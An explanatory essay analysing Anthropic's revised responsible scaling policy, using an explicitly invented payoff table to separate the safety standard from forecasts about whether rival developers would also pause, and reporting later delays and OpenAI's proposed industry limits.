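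The new policy combines the question of how safe a model has to be, which requires a standard, with the question of what rivals will do if one developer stops, which requires a forecast. Answering one doesn't answer the other. A model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe does not become safer when a competitor builds one just as dangerous. If Anthropic's forecast is correct, a developer can hold its model to the right standard and still make the world more dangerous by pausing.

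The table gives invented chances of a catastrophe, depending on what Anthropic and a single rival do.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic pauses** | 2% | 11% |
| **Anthropic continues** | 8% | 10% |

If the rival is certain to continue, Anthropic makes things slightly worse by pausing. But if Anthropic cares only about safety, it should pause whenever the chance that the rival will pause too is above one in seven. If it also counts its lost business as equal to three extra percentage points of risk, that chance has to be above 57 per cent. If pausing alone would reduce the danger to 9 per cent instead of raising it to 11, a company that cared only about safety should pause whatever its rival did. Nobody has measured any of these figures, so the case for the new policy depends heavily on a forecast that is hard to check.

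An Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The February policy still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

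The word "every" makes the second promise weaker than it may sound. If five competitors each have an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them do is 33 per cent. If other companies make similar promises, each may also wait for the others to act first.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think such promises from AI companies are worthless. If they are right, the change has a drawback that the table leaves out, because a company's promise to pause can persuade its rivals only if those rivals believe it.

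Anthropic separates the two questions in the risk reports that the policy requires. It promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. Readers can therefore accept Anthropic's assessment of the danger and reject its forecast about rivals, or the reverse. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

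Later events provide some evidence about that forecast. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for competitors to do the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he thought a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent that day, so investors don't seem to have thought the delay very damaging, though one day's price is weak evidence. A company can evidently stop for a few weeks without serious harm to its business, but that doesn't show it could stop for a year.

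On the same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities before developers show that their safeguards are good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards. Amodei wants the law to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If a government enforced such a rule on every developer, Anthropic would no longer need to guess whether its rivals would stop, but someone would still have to decide what counts as safe.
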